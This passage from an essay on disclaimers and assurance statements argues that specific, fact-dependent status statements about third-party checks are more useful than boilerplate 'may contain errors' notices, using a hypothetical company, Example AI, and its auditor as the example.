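Critics can fairly object that most people skip disclaimers and that companies often write them mainly to protect themselves. The first objection is consistent with the results for the auditor's "other information" section, whose standard wording made no visible difference to investors. As for the second, a notice that a document "may contain errors" and that readers use it at their own risk may help the company in court without helping readers decide which page to trust.

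Hodge's labels did change what investors believed, though. They were short, and readers could use them without understanding auditing standards. The auditor's section, by contrast, is several sentences of technical language inside a report that many investors never open. Publishers should probably still use labels, but put them where people are already looking.

One way to tell a useful statement from a purely protective one is to ask whether it would have to change if the facts did. Example AI would have to rewrite its status statement if Smith & Co. gave assurance on a second figure, but it could leave "may contain errors" in place forever.

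Even if few people read the statement, a journalist, an insurer or a customer's security team may look for the limits of the assurance and report them to others. Writing the statement is also useful inside the company, because somebody has to find out what the practitioner covered.

Even a good status statement can't make up for a misleading headline. If Example AI put "independently audited" in large type on its launch page, most visitors would never reach the statement on the first page of the card. If a company tests its page and finds that readers still can't tell what Smith & Co. checked, it should change the headline or remove the logo before adding to the disclaimer.
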